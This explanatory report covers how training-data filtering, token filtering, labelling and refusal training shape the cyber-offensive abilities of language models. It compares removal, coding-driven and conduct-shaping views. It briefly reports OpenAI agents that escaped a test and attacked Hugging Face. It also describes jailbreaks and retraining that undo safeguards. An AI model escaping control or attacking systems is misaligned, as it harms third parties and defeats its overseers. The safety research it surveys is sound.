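# Controlling what AI models produce in cybersecurity by choosing their training data

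## How training data shapes what a model writes

Large language models are computer programs that produce text and software code. Developers create them by running a learning procedure over a very large collection of text, rather than by writing rules for them to follow. The procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights or parameters, until the model's output resembles the text in the collection. What a model can write therefore depends heavily on what its developer chose to include in that collection.

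In computer security, the knowledge that helps a programmer protect a system also helps an intruder break into it, so specialists call it dual-use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, notes that AI systems able to write working code also help create malware. A developer can try to limit the harm by adding safeguards to the finished model or by changing the data it learns from. Data curation means any deliberate choice about that data, whether to remove, leave out, reweight, label, rewrite or add material. Filtering, its best-known form, means removing documents or parts of documents because of their content.

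### Predicting the next token

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Software cuts each document into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every position in the document the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next, and the training procedure compares this guess with the token that does come next. For a document of T tokens the penalty, or loss, is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

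which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token. If the model gave the true token a probability of 50%, that position costs 0.69; at 1% it costs 4.6. The procedure then shifts the weights slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples.

Learning to predict tokens can give a model skills. For example, a web page might describe a programming error and then print the corrected code. A model whose weights capture something of how the error works will predict the correction better than one that has only learned which words are common. Its loss will be lower, so training favours weights of that kind. The loss formula has no term for whether the text is safe to know. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, describe pretraining as conferring capabilities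 more or less indiscriminately.

A model can learn to produce a kind of text from small amounts of it in the training data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, could produce basic French after its developers trained it on English documents containing occasional French phrases. Security material is similarly scattered through changelogs, forum answers and code comments.

### What the later stages add

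Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a selected body of data. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an intermediate stage that strengthens mathematics, coding and reasoning while keeping general skills intact. The term has no standard definition (*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, 2025), but mid-training consistently uses less data than pretraining and more than the stages that follow. For example, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained research models on 500 billion tokens of general text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructive and specialised documents.

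Training data can greatly affect how well a model codes. *ZGCM-1* (2026) tested successive versions of an open model for mathematics and search after briefly fine-tuning each on the same data. The score on HumanEval+, a programming test, rose from 43.29% for the version taken at the end of general pretraining to 73.78% for the one taken at the end of mid-training. The paper cautions that this was not a strict ablation, in which the versions would differ in only one ingredient, because the last version had three passes over the fine-tuning data and the earlier ones had two.

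Fine-tuning is further training on a small data set, often of sample conversations, and it determines how the model responds to a user. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from its own attempts at a task instead of from texts. The developer builds an RL environment, which is a task with automatic scoring, and the model tries the task many times. Training then raises the probability of the choices that led to high scores. The scores must be based on something a program can check. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a general-purpose model from a group of Chinese institutions, lists execution results, changes in the state of the environment and submitted files as the things checked.

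Researchers disagree about how much new skill reinforcement learning creates. They often measure it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries scores 0.1% at k = 1 but about 63% at k = 1,000. In some experiments, reinforcement learning greatly improves the model's first attempt, but the pretrained base model catches up when k is large enough, which suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes rare successes common. In other experiments, models learn to combine skills they had never combined before.

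Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that what reinforcement learning can add depends on the base model. It amplifies full solutions that the model already produces now and then, but if the model has every component skill and never combines them, the scoring program has nothing to reward. Qu tested this on artificial tasks with three small models. Versions that performed each component reliably could still fail to improve, while a modest number of worked examples of the whole combination made large gains possible. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) similarly reports true gains only on tasks at the edge of what the model could do. With the same amount of computing, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest unfamiliar problems.

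None of these experiments involved hacking. If the pattern holds for hacking, leaving security tasks out of reinforcement learning would keep a model from becoming reliable at a skill it already partly has, but would not remove the knowledge it learned from text.

Sources also disagree about mid-training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says it is meant to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, not to teach it anything new. It cites an experiment in which one recipe improved Qwen models but failed on Llama models, whose earlier training included less reasoning material. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), on software engineering agents, says that mid-training shapes a model's knowledge, while fine-tuning teaches specific behaviours. The second description seems more accurate for security facts, as the treatment of a single flaw record suggests.

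### One flaw record on its way through training

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security, and an exploit is a program or input that does so. When researchers find a vulnerability, they usually report it to Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue. Each entry lists the flaw's number, a short description, the affected products, a severity score, the type of weakness and often a link to the repaired code. Defenders rely on these entries to know what to fix.

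In pretraining, a CVE entry is one more web page, probably in several copies, alongside blog posts that discuss it. Mid-training can expand it into much more training text. *MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, 2026) adapted two Qwen models for security work, starting from a small expert-checked collection that included CVE entries. A language model paraphrased each document, rewrote it as a blog post or textbook chapter, and turned it into short questions and answers. If the document included a severity score or weakness type, the language model also explained and justified it. Another automated pass graded the results and discarded anything below 8 out of 10. The Qwen models then learned from the remaining text by ordinary next-token prediction.

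For fine-tuning, the developers turned the same documents into conversations between a security expert and a questioner, such as a student, a security officer or a "red team" operator, who attacks systems with permission to test them. Mean accuracy on public security benchmarks rose by 13.1 percentage points for the smaller model and 8.6 for the larger. Ablations indicated that the gains came from mid-training and fine-tuning. Ovadia and colleagues did not expect the final stage, which used general examples of preferred and less preferred answers, to add security skill. The developers took these measurements themselves, and most of the tests are multiple-choice, so they measure knowledge of security more than the ability to break into systems.

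Developers can also turn CVE records into training tasks. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) screened public CVE records, kept 119,732 as candidates, and produced 69,854 runnable environments in which a model must find a flaw and then exploit or repair it. One record can yield several environments or none. *CyberFactory* (2026) describes training examples, built from CVE material by its developers, that cover reproducing flaws, repairing them, and answering questions about them. The resulting model scored 28.5 points higher than the Qwen 3.5 model it was trained from, again by the developers' own measurement, but they have not yet tested repair and question answering as rigorously.

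At each stage the developer could have done something else with the record:

| Stage | Choices open to the developer |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Remove the page, or only the sensitive tokens in it; show it more or less often; put a label in front of it |
| Mid-training | Leave security sources out of the selection; rewrite the record as a lesson in prevention; change its share of the mixture |
| Fine-tuning | Add conversations about repair; leave out conversations about attack; add examples of refusal |
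| Reinforcement learning | Build the repair task without the exploit task; change how often each comes up |

A developer can leave out an exploit task by not building it, but to remove a page from a pretraining collection, someone has to recognise it among hundreds of millions of others. Removal can also target single tokens, which Rathi and Radford either hid behind a placeholder or let the model read without learning to predict them. If a developer labels a passage instead, the model still learns it, but together with a marker that the developer can later use to steer output away from text of that kind.

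A single vulnerability record can provide training data for both attack and defence. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), which argues for specialised security models, derives an example of each from the same CVE entry. A developer who filters out that entry loses the source of both examples.

### Capability and propensity

A model's capabilities are what it can do when it tries, and its propensities are what it tends to do when it could do otherwise. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) and the European Union's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models both make this distinction. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the code lists offensive cyber skill as a capability and a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways as a propensity.

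Training data can change what information a model can reproduce without changing how likely it is to help attackers, and vice versa. If a developer removes every document about an obscure flaw, the model cannot recite the details, but it is no less likely to try to help an attacker. If the developer instead keeps those documents and adds a thousand conversations in which an assistant declines to help attackers, the model becomes less likely to help, but the details are still in its weights.

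O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits capabilities better than propensities, at least where the capability rests on precise knowledge. They removed weapons-related biology text and measured the effect with a proxy benchmark, a test of related but less dangerous knowledge. The filtered models scored much lower and were slow to relearn the material. Other groups had filtered out toxic text, and after safety training their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that precise facts come from a small set of documents, which a developer can remove, while rudeness or readiness to comply needs no precise knowledge and can still arise after filtering. Nobody in these studies tested hacking. Their view also fits poorly with the EU code, which gives a propensity as its example of what data filtering might prevent.

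Refusal training changes a model's propensity to answer harmful requests. The developer collects such requests, pairs them with answers that decline, and fine-tunes the model on the pairs until it is likely to decline. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath, and that a little more fine-tuning can revive them. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, rank the methods by depth. They call changes to pretraining data fundamental, changes made after pretraining persistent but shallower, and controls at the time of use superficial. Even when information is missing from the pretraining data, a model can still use it if later training or the user's prompt supplies it.

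Three other controls apply after a model is trained. Unlearning changes the model to remove particular knowledge. Output classifiers are separate programs that check a model's output and block what they recognise as harmful. Access limits restrict who may use a model or its strongest functions. They are impossible to enforce on an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and alter its parameters.

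### Three kinds of harmful output

People who talk about "harmful code" from a model may have quite different events in mind.

A model may give insecure code to a user who has no harmful intent, such as a login page with a vulnerability. The model may not have learned to write the page safely, or it may have learned how and still reproduce the careless version, which is common in public code. Training on better examples is a more natural remedy than removing material about attacks. Removal might not help and could make the problem worse, since a model that was never trained on examples of a flaw is less likely to avoid it.

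A model will give a user a working exploit or a piece of malware only if it is both able and willing to do so. Developers can filter the training data to reduce the ability, or use refusal training to reduce the willingness. Both are difficult to apply well because a tester with permission to attack a system may send exactly the same request as a malicious user.

**A model can carry out attacks as an agent**, using tools to run commands, read the results and try again. It may attack because a person told it to, or because breaking into a system helps it reach some other goal. The EU code's definition of cyber offence covers much of this, including automated discovery of vulnerabilities, the use of exploits in operations and the scaling up of attacks. To succeed, a model needs to know about vulnerabilities and persist over many steps. RL environments train that persistence even when the task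 is ordinary programming.

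## Three views on controlling cyber output through data

People who want models to give attackers less help disagree about what training data can do. Some would remove dangerous material before training. Others doubt that this can achieve much, because a model learns most of what hacking requires by learning to program. A third group would leave the knowledge in and use chosen examples to shape what the model does with it. The disagreement does not follow company lines. Rathi, who argues for filtering, works at Anthropic, and Anthropic researchers also wrote the best-known statement that hacking skill comes with coding skill.

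### Remove the material

The case for removal starts from the claim that a model cannot reveal what it never learned. In a post for the research group EleutherAI, O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model without bomb-making knowledge is little help to a bomber, even if it never refuses a request. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets past a model's refusal training, can get a model to answer, but it does not supply the missing facts unless the attacker already has them and includes them in the prompt.

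The next premise is that safeguards added later do not remove the knowledge from the model. Rathi and Radford consider it extremely difficult to remove a skill that a model has learned in pretraining. They describe a "perpetual cat-and-mouse game" in which developers block one jailbreak and users find another. They see unlearning as little better, because a model's internals are not organised in a way that lets someone cut out a single skill. Filtering avoids that problem because the developer only has to find the text that teaches the skill, rather than locate the skill in the weights.

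Removing material from the training data also gains nothing unless the model's ignorance is harder to undo than refusal. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. O'Brien and colleagues concede that computing power will not stop a determined attacker, because someone who can retrain a model briefly can almost certainly keep going for longer. They expect the main limit to be access to good training material. The biology collection they used has 24,453 documents, and its makers reported spending over $200,000 on it and the related tests. Someone trying to make a weapon might need rarer documents and more expert help.

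That premise looks weaker for hacking, because vulnerability records are public by design and developers already turn tens of thousands of them into practice tasks.

Finally, removal has to leave the model's other abilities intact. In biology, filtering reduced general ability so little that O'Brien and colleagues came to see filtering too little as a more common worry than filtering too much. They would also filter closed models, because developers can monitor what users ask but will not catch every attack. If a model still lacks the removed knowledge after testers try hard to retrain it, its developer has evidence that the model is unable to do harm in that field, rather than just trained to refuse.

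Two Chinese companies have acted on this reasoning in cybersecurity. Moonshot AI introduced its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in October 2026 and, according to The Indian Express, said it had removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and RL environments while keeping general coding skill. The company's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This goal is much more modest than keeping a model ignorant of hacking, since a model that is very good at hacking can still meet it if another model is better. ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reports that Moonshot admits K3.1 Pro can still identify security flaws but says other advanced models do so better.

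Tencent did something similar with its Hy4 model in November. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company left material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing systems for weaknesses out of the training data, but kept material on identifying software flaws and helping to fix them. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that the cyber ability of models "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm".

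Ding and Anderson, who report Yao's remark in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, link the releases to a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure. The companies may therefore have been concerned about regulators as well as attackers, so their choices are weak evidence that filtering works. Alibaba, facing the same proposal, withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model.

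### Hacking skill comes with coding skill

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that proved unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities" and that the capabilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They added that the same improvements made the model better at both repairing and exploiting vulnerabilities.

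Their description of a typical test makes this plausible. The model reads a program's source code and guesses where a flaw might be. It runs the program to check the guess, adding debugging code or using a debugger as needed, and repeats this until it can report a flaw or conclude that there is none. Programmers track down ordinary bugs in much the same way. Writing an exploit also takes a detailed understanding of how memory and operating systems behave, but so does writing fast, reliable systems software. Both jobs require the model to keep going after many failed attempts, and developers train for that persistence because customers want models to finish long tasks.

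On this argument, a developer cannot remove what a model needs for hacking without also removing what makes it useful. Deleting vulnerability records would remove some facts but not the method. Carlini and colleagues point to flaws that the model could not have memorised because nobody had previously recorded them, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

However, the model might still have learned from security writing which kinds of mistake to look for. Anthropic's statement that it did not explicitly train for hacking describes the company's aim, and it would be true even if the model had read thousands of exploit write-ups in pretraining. Anthropic's account is good evidence that a developer can unintentionally produce a model that is good at hacking. It is weaker evidence that ordinary code would have been enough. Only a comparison with a model trained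 without the security material could show that.

Irregular, an outside company that tests the hacking ability of AI models, holds a view close to Anthropic's. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) compares Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, with the strongest closed models. It concludes that the remaining gap appears to lie "less in basic cybersecurity knowledge" than in reliability and efficiency over long operations, where a model has to recover from setbacks and turn partial progress into a confirmed result. If Irregular is right, filtering out security facts removes knowledge that capable models already have in plenty, but doesn't remove the reliability and efficiency that distinguish the best of them.

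Another explanation for the same gap does involve training data. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects K3's weakness at exploits to alleged distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable model, but the accusation is unproven. K3 also trailed in mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, so its weakness was not limited to security.

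Moonshot's experience with its next model, K3.1 Pro, can support either side. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that, while preparing the model, the company found that security content and vulnerability-research tasks had ended up in its mid-training data and RL environments. Collecting good programming material apparently brings in hacking material too, as someone who thinks the two are inseparable would expect. But Moonshot identified and removed that material, and the resulting model lost some of its skill on the company's own test while keeping most of it.

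Z.ai, another Chinese developer, made the opposite choice. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it trained its GLM-5.3 model specifically for security work, then delayed the public release of the weights while it strengthened its safeguards. The company presumably expected this training to add something that general coding practice would not. This makes a moderate version of the argument more believable than the extreme one: ordinary coding practice makes a model much better at hacking, and deliberate security practice improves it further.

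Someone who accepts even the moderate version will look for controls outside the training data. Anthropic, for example, first gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so they could start repairing important software before comparable models became widely available.

### Keep the knowledge and shape the conduct

Defenders have to find flaws before attackers do, so a model without attack skills is less useful to them. The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, regards AI hacking skill as dual-use and says it could significantly strengthen defence. Carlini and colleagues compare language models to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. When security researchers began using fuzzers, some people feared that attackers would benefit. Attackers did use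 them, but fuzzers are now a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the same course in the long run, but warn that attackers could gain first if developers release models carelessly.

An incident in July 2026 showed why defenders might want their own capable model. OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?* reports that Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model to help limit the damage. In the opinion column *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, Wei (2026) takes the episode as proof that closed models are not inherently safer.

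The case counts against removing security knowledge, since a model without it might have been less helpful. It counts equally against clumsy refusal training, because a model's knowledge can't help the victim of an attack if the model refuses the victim's request. Controlling a model's conduct instead of its knowledge therefore requires a model that can distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones.

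Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, try to show how training could produce one. They work at NAVER AI Lab, part of a South Korean internet company, and their slogan is "conditioning, not suppression". They begin with the observation that in a dual-use field the dangerous and the harmless knowledge "share vocabulary, concepts, and causal structure". Any method that makes the dangerous part less accessible will therefore tend to damage the harmless part:

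- Refusal training can teach a model to react to surface features of a question, so that it turns away harmless questions that merely sound dangerous.
- Unlearning can damage neighbouring knowledge, because the model stores the two together.
- Filtering "permanently destroys content that may serve legitimate purposes".

They also argue that a model refuses more precisely if it has learned the answers it is meant to withhold. Its refusals can then depend on what an answer would contain, whereas a model that has learned only to refuse has to rely on how the question looks.

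Lee and colleagues train such a model with a method they call Token Inoculation. They place a special marker before hazardous sentences in a further round of pretraining, then fine-tune the model to give the hazardous answer when the marker is present and to refuse when it is absent. The company serving the model never supplies the marker to the public, so users should see only the refusals.

The method depends on the company keeping control of the model. Lee and colleagues assume that users can see only its output, and they explicitly exclude an attacker who holds the weights. Most of their experiments concern biology, with one transfer to cybersecurity. Their argument gives Anthropic or OpenAI a reason to keep security knowledge in a closed model, but is little help to Moonshot, which intends to publish its weights.

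Researchers who favour filtering have responded to the claim that models need to know what they refuse. An earlier paper on toxic text summed up that claim as "Safety is not about censorship". O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it applies to propensities but not to precise knowledge. Rathi and Radford go further, reporting that their models learned to refuse medical questions more readily after token filtering had removed medical text. Both they and Lee and colleagues could be right, because refusing reliably within a subject differs from refusing only its dangerous questions. Selective refusal matters more for a security product, since many of the legitimate questions it receives sound like an attacker's.

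### Where the views fit together

A developer can combine removal with conduct training. O'Brien and colleagues recommend several layers of defence and do not expect filtering to make a model well behaved. Tencent combines the approaches in a similar way by dropping attack material and continuing to train on repair, although this assumes that attack material can be cleanly separated from repair material.

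The case for leaving knowledge out of training data is strongest when a company publishes a model's weights, because it can then no longer watch how people use the model or withdraw it. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. A company that keeps the weights has more options. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could train a model without the dual-use material and then let only trusted users, such as defenders, connect the model to a database that contains it. For hacking, this works only to the extent that what the model lacks is information it can look up rather than skill it acquires through practice.

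Someone who believes that most hacking skill comes from coding can also support some filtering. Moonshot only needed its model to stay behind the best available models at hacking, not to be ignorant of it. Filtering could achieve that by removing a small advantage at the top of the skill range. Such a reduction may not protect anyone, because an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for a particular target, which may be poorly defended.

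### The questions that divide them

Six disagreements remain, and evidence could move each of them.

1. **Can a developer keep a field of knowledge out of a model?** Security knowledge is scattered through ordinary programming text, so a filter may miss some of it, and a model might also work out missing facts from what remains.

2. **Does hacking separate from coding?** Supporters of removal need a model that loses much of its attacking skill and little of its programming skill. K3.1 Pro is an awkward example for them: Colville, in *Closing in on Mythos 5*, notes that it came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key benchmark despite the filtering.

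3. **Does the gap last?** A filtered model may relearn the material through retraining or read it through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues claim only that filtering resists retraining, and they hope this is enough against attackers who have little data. Defenders of filtering in cybersecurity have to say which attackers those would be.

4. **Can training instil conduct that holds?** Keeping the knowledge is safe only if the model's good behaviour survives jailbreaks, unfamiliar situations and long tasks in which breaking a rule would help it succeed. A model that refuses a written request for an exploit may still use one as an agent.

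5. **Can a developer foresee what the data will teach?** Anthropic obtained hacking skill it had not explicitly trained for, and Moonshot found security tasks it had not planned to include. Filtering carries its own uncertainty, since O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may change a model in ways that standard tests miss. If developers cannot predict these effects, they have to measure them after training, when changing course is expensive.

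6. **Who bears the cost?** Tencent excluded material on testing systems for weaknesses, which is a routine part of defence. Large companies may get access to a stronger restricted model, while a small organisation may have only the filtered open one. Moonshot itself argues that open models help more organisations to secure their own software, including old systems that receive little attention, and the skill it removed is part of what that work requires.

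## Can filtering keep a field of knowledge out of a model?

Filtering can largely keep a subject in biology or medicine out of a model. Researchers have trained models on filtered data that score at or near chance on questions about the removed subject and do about as well as models trained on unfiltered data on most other things. No experiment has shown the same for hacking, and the result may not simply carry over because of how filters identify the text to remove and what tests of filtering measure.

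### How a developer builds a filter

A developer must first decide what text to remove. The concern is how people might use a model, but a filter can only sort text, so the developer has to choose a kind of text as a proxy for dangerous uses. O'Brien and colleagues based their choice on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that they used as a proxy benchmark. One question is about which viral vectors carry genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. For a real product, a developer would also have to draw a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable uses of such knowledge, a problem the researchers say they did not address.

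The next step is to collect examples of text to remove and text to keep. O'Brien and colleagues assembled 198,184 documents, including papers on the hazardous topics, general text, and ordinary biology papers so that the filter could learn to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic generated examples with its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, without using any labelled documents. The harmless examples were the model's answers to chemistry and biology exam questions, and the harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions about weapons from a version of the model trained only to be helpful.

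There are too many documents to examine each one closely, so it helps to start with a crude screen. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model list key terms from the papers in the WMDP biology collection, and they let through any document that contained fewer than two of those terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed. In the full procedure, a classifier (a small model trained to sort text) then estimates the probability that each document that didn't pass is hazardous.

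The developer sets a threshold and removes everything that scores above it. A lower threshold raises recall, the share of hazardous documents that the filter finds, but usually reduces precision, the share of removed documents that really were hazardous. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, put the biology filter at 98% recall and 44% precision. At those rates, for every 100 hazardous documents in the collection the filter removes 98 and takes about 125 harmless ones with them. O'Brien's group chose to err in that direction. To compare classifiers, researchers often combine the two rates into one number,

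F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which is 1 for a perfect classifier.

After filtering the data, the developer has to train a new model from scratch, because a model already trained on the removed documents has learned from them. Researchers also train a second model on unfiltered text for comparison, and give both models the same amount of text. In the biology experiment, some of the filtered models' text was repeated so that they trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one. Otherwise a lower biology score might only mean that the model had trained on less text overall. Running the filter took 80 processors about a day and a half, and the classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computing that went into training. Testing a different threshold properly takes far more computing, because it means training another model.

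Finally, the researchers test both models on the removed subject, on neighbouring subjects and on general ability. If all three scores fall together, the filter has only made the model worse overall.

### Removing weapons biology from a 6.9-billion-parameter model

By 2025 several large developers had said that they filtered harmful content out of their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that said precisely what it removed, how much, and how well the filtering worked. They provided those details for biology in their own experiment, in which they trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters and compared two filters with no filter.

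The stronger filter removed every document that the word list flagged, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the mid-training documents. The weaker filter did the same with the pretraining data but sent flagged mid-training documents on to the classifier. The classifier cleared nearly half of them, so the weaker filter removed only 4.96% of the mid-training documents. To keep the amount of scientific text about the same, the researchers replaced the removed documents with others that the word list had flagged and the classifier had cleared.

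A model can score above chance on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also built a second test of 1,076 questions, which compares the probability the model assigns to each answer when the choices aren't shown together.

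The filtered models did no better than guessing on the second test. They also scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice test, though circuit breaking lowered the score slightly more. Circuit breaking is further training that scrambles a finished model's internal response to hazardous text. The unfiltered model scored above 50% on the public version of WMDP-Bio, so the filter had a fair amount of knowledge to keep out. Outside biology, the filtered models showed no apparent net loss in general knowledge, common-sense reasoning or reading comprehension.

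Filtering also held up when the researchers tried to teach the models the removed material. Earlier safeguards for open-weight models had generally failed within several hundred steps of retraining. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens of biology text, and were the most resistant models tested in all but one comparison. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but the filtered models still lacked the removed knowledge. This result might matter more to ordinary users, because companies often retrain models on their own documents with no bad intent, and a safeguard that disappears when they do so is of little use.

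Filtering's weakness was that models could still use information supplied in the prompt. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested models on each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two safeguards complement each other, but no model withstood retraining combined with a passage in the prompt.

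O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find a passage, a person could read it without the model. That is a good answer when the passage contains the fact the person wanted. It is weaker in security, because a person who reads a vulnerability record still has to write the exploit, and a model that programs well might write it for them.

The group also rewrote the biology papers with false information and added these versions to mid-training, hoping that a model trained on false information would be harder to correct than one that had learned nothing about the subject. The method failed, and training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because reading anything that resembled biology helped them guess. The result suggests that adding misleading text to a collection is riskier than removing text from it.

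All these results come from text-only models that were weaker than other open models of similar size and had not been trained for conversation. The researchers also warn that a better attack than theirs might have recovered more.

### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Chen and colleagues compared six ways of recognising text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The cheapest searched for particular names. The best used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each document against written rules and reached an F1 of 0.96 on the synthetic examples, but it would have cost too much to run on a whole pretraining collection. The researchers chose a much smaller fine-tuned model, which reached 0.94.

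They also tried using both classifiers, one after the other. To their surprise, the model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They guess that this happened because real training documents differ from the synthetic ones on which the rules-based classifier had scored so well. For a security filter too, a high score on examples written by a language model may be a poor predictor of how well it works on the web.

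With the chosen filter, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The questions have four choices, so a model that knows nothing should get 25%, and the researchers measured the change against that floor:

((33.7 − 25) − (30.8 − 25)) / (33.7 − 25) = (8.7 − 5.8) / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

The reported 33% reduction is thus a third of a small margin, a drop of 2.9 percentage points in raw accuracy. Both accuracies have an uncertainty of 0.4 points, and at the extremes of those ranges the reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%.

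Performance on prose, code, general knowledge and harmless natural science did not drop significantly, and the results for mathematics were too noisy to read much into. The code result is encouraging but is limited evidence about cybersecurity. Few documents about nerve agents also teach programming, so a weapons filter would rarely remove code, whereas a filter for exploits would constantly have to sort documents that contain it.

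The effect was much smaller than in the open experiment, probably in part because Chen and colleagues chose their threshold to avoid any significant harm to useful abilities, whereas O'Brien's group preferred to err towards removing too much. Chen's unfiltered model also knew less to begin with, scoring only 8.7 points above guessing. If the questions Chen's group used can be gamed as WMDP-Bio's can, some of the remaining 5.8 points may reflect test-taking skill. The group left it to later work to measure how much of the lost knowledge a model would regain through retraining or from a prompt that supplies relevant information.

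### Removing tokens instead of documents

Both experiments removed whole documents, but hazardous knowledge often takes up only a sentence or two of a document about something else. Rathi and Radford, who filtered medical text, give the example of a web page that praises a water-saving way of growing vegetables and mentions in passing that sterile conditions reduce the risk of illness from E. coli and salmonella. A document filter has to either remove the whole page or keep the medical content along with the rest. Training that skips only the medical tokens can still use the rest of the page.

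The difficulty is that nobody has a stock of documents in which every token carries a label. Rathi and Radford made one in several stages:

1. They ran text through an existing language model and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. Many of these features respond to a recognisable subject.
2. Another language model described each feature in words, and a third picked out those that had to do with medicine. About 600 survived a quality check.
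3. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. Its neighbours then counted too if they activated at least one, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" would go, and not just its last word.
4. They trained a small, cheap classifier to imitate these labels, and ran that over the whole pretraining collection. On web documents it reached an F1 of 0.894.

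Their classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, because context can change what the token means. Their example is "virus", which may be a term from virology or from computer security.

The comparison of the two methods used models of 521 million parameters, trained on data with 3% to 50% of all tokens filtered out. When both methods reduced the models' knowledge of medicine by the same amount, token filtering removed less of their knowledge of biology, the neighbouring subject that the filtering was meant to preserve.

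Removing more documents is a poor substitute for filtering precisely. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from the Wikipedia training data for one small model, and removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well for another. The wider filter made biology only slightly harder to relearn, raising the retraining needed to restore it from 85 million tokens to 92 million.

Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and asked how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. To match the largest model trained with medical tokens removed, an unfiltered model would need about one seven-thousandth of the computing used to train that model. With document filtering, it would need about one-thirtieth. Larger models evidently benefit more from training on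 medical text, and filtered models don't get that benefit.

Those figures measure how well a model predicts text, which token filtering interferes with, so the researchers also tested their largest models with questions. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores fell slightly in biology but not in other sciences or the humanities. When the models answered health questions in their own words, those trained with token filtering were correct far less often than the unfiltered one, and one answer began by calling bone cysts a type of bacteria. The paper gives both a tenfold and a twentyfold difference in how often the answers were correct.

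The researchers compared filtering with an unlearning method called RMU, which fine-tunes a finished model until text on the unwanted subject produces nearly random internal activity. They then retrained every model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with medical tokens removed needed 13 times as much text to recover as the unlearned model, while the model with filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as much.

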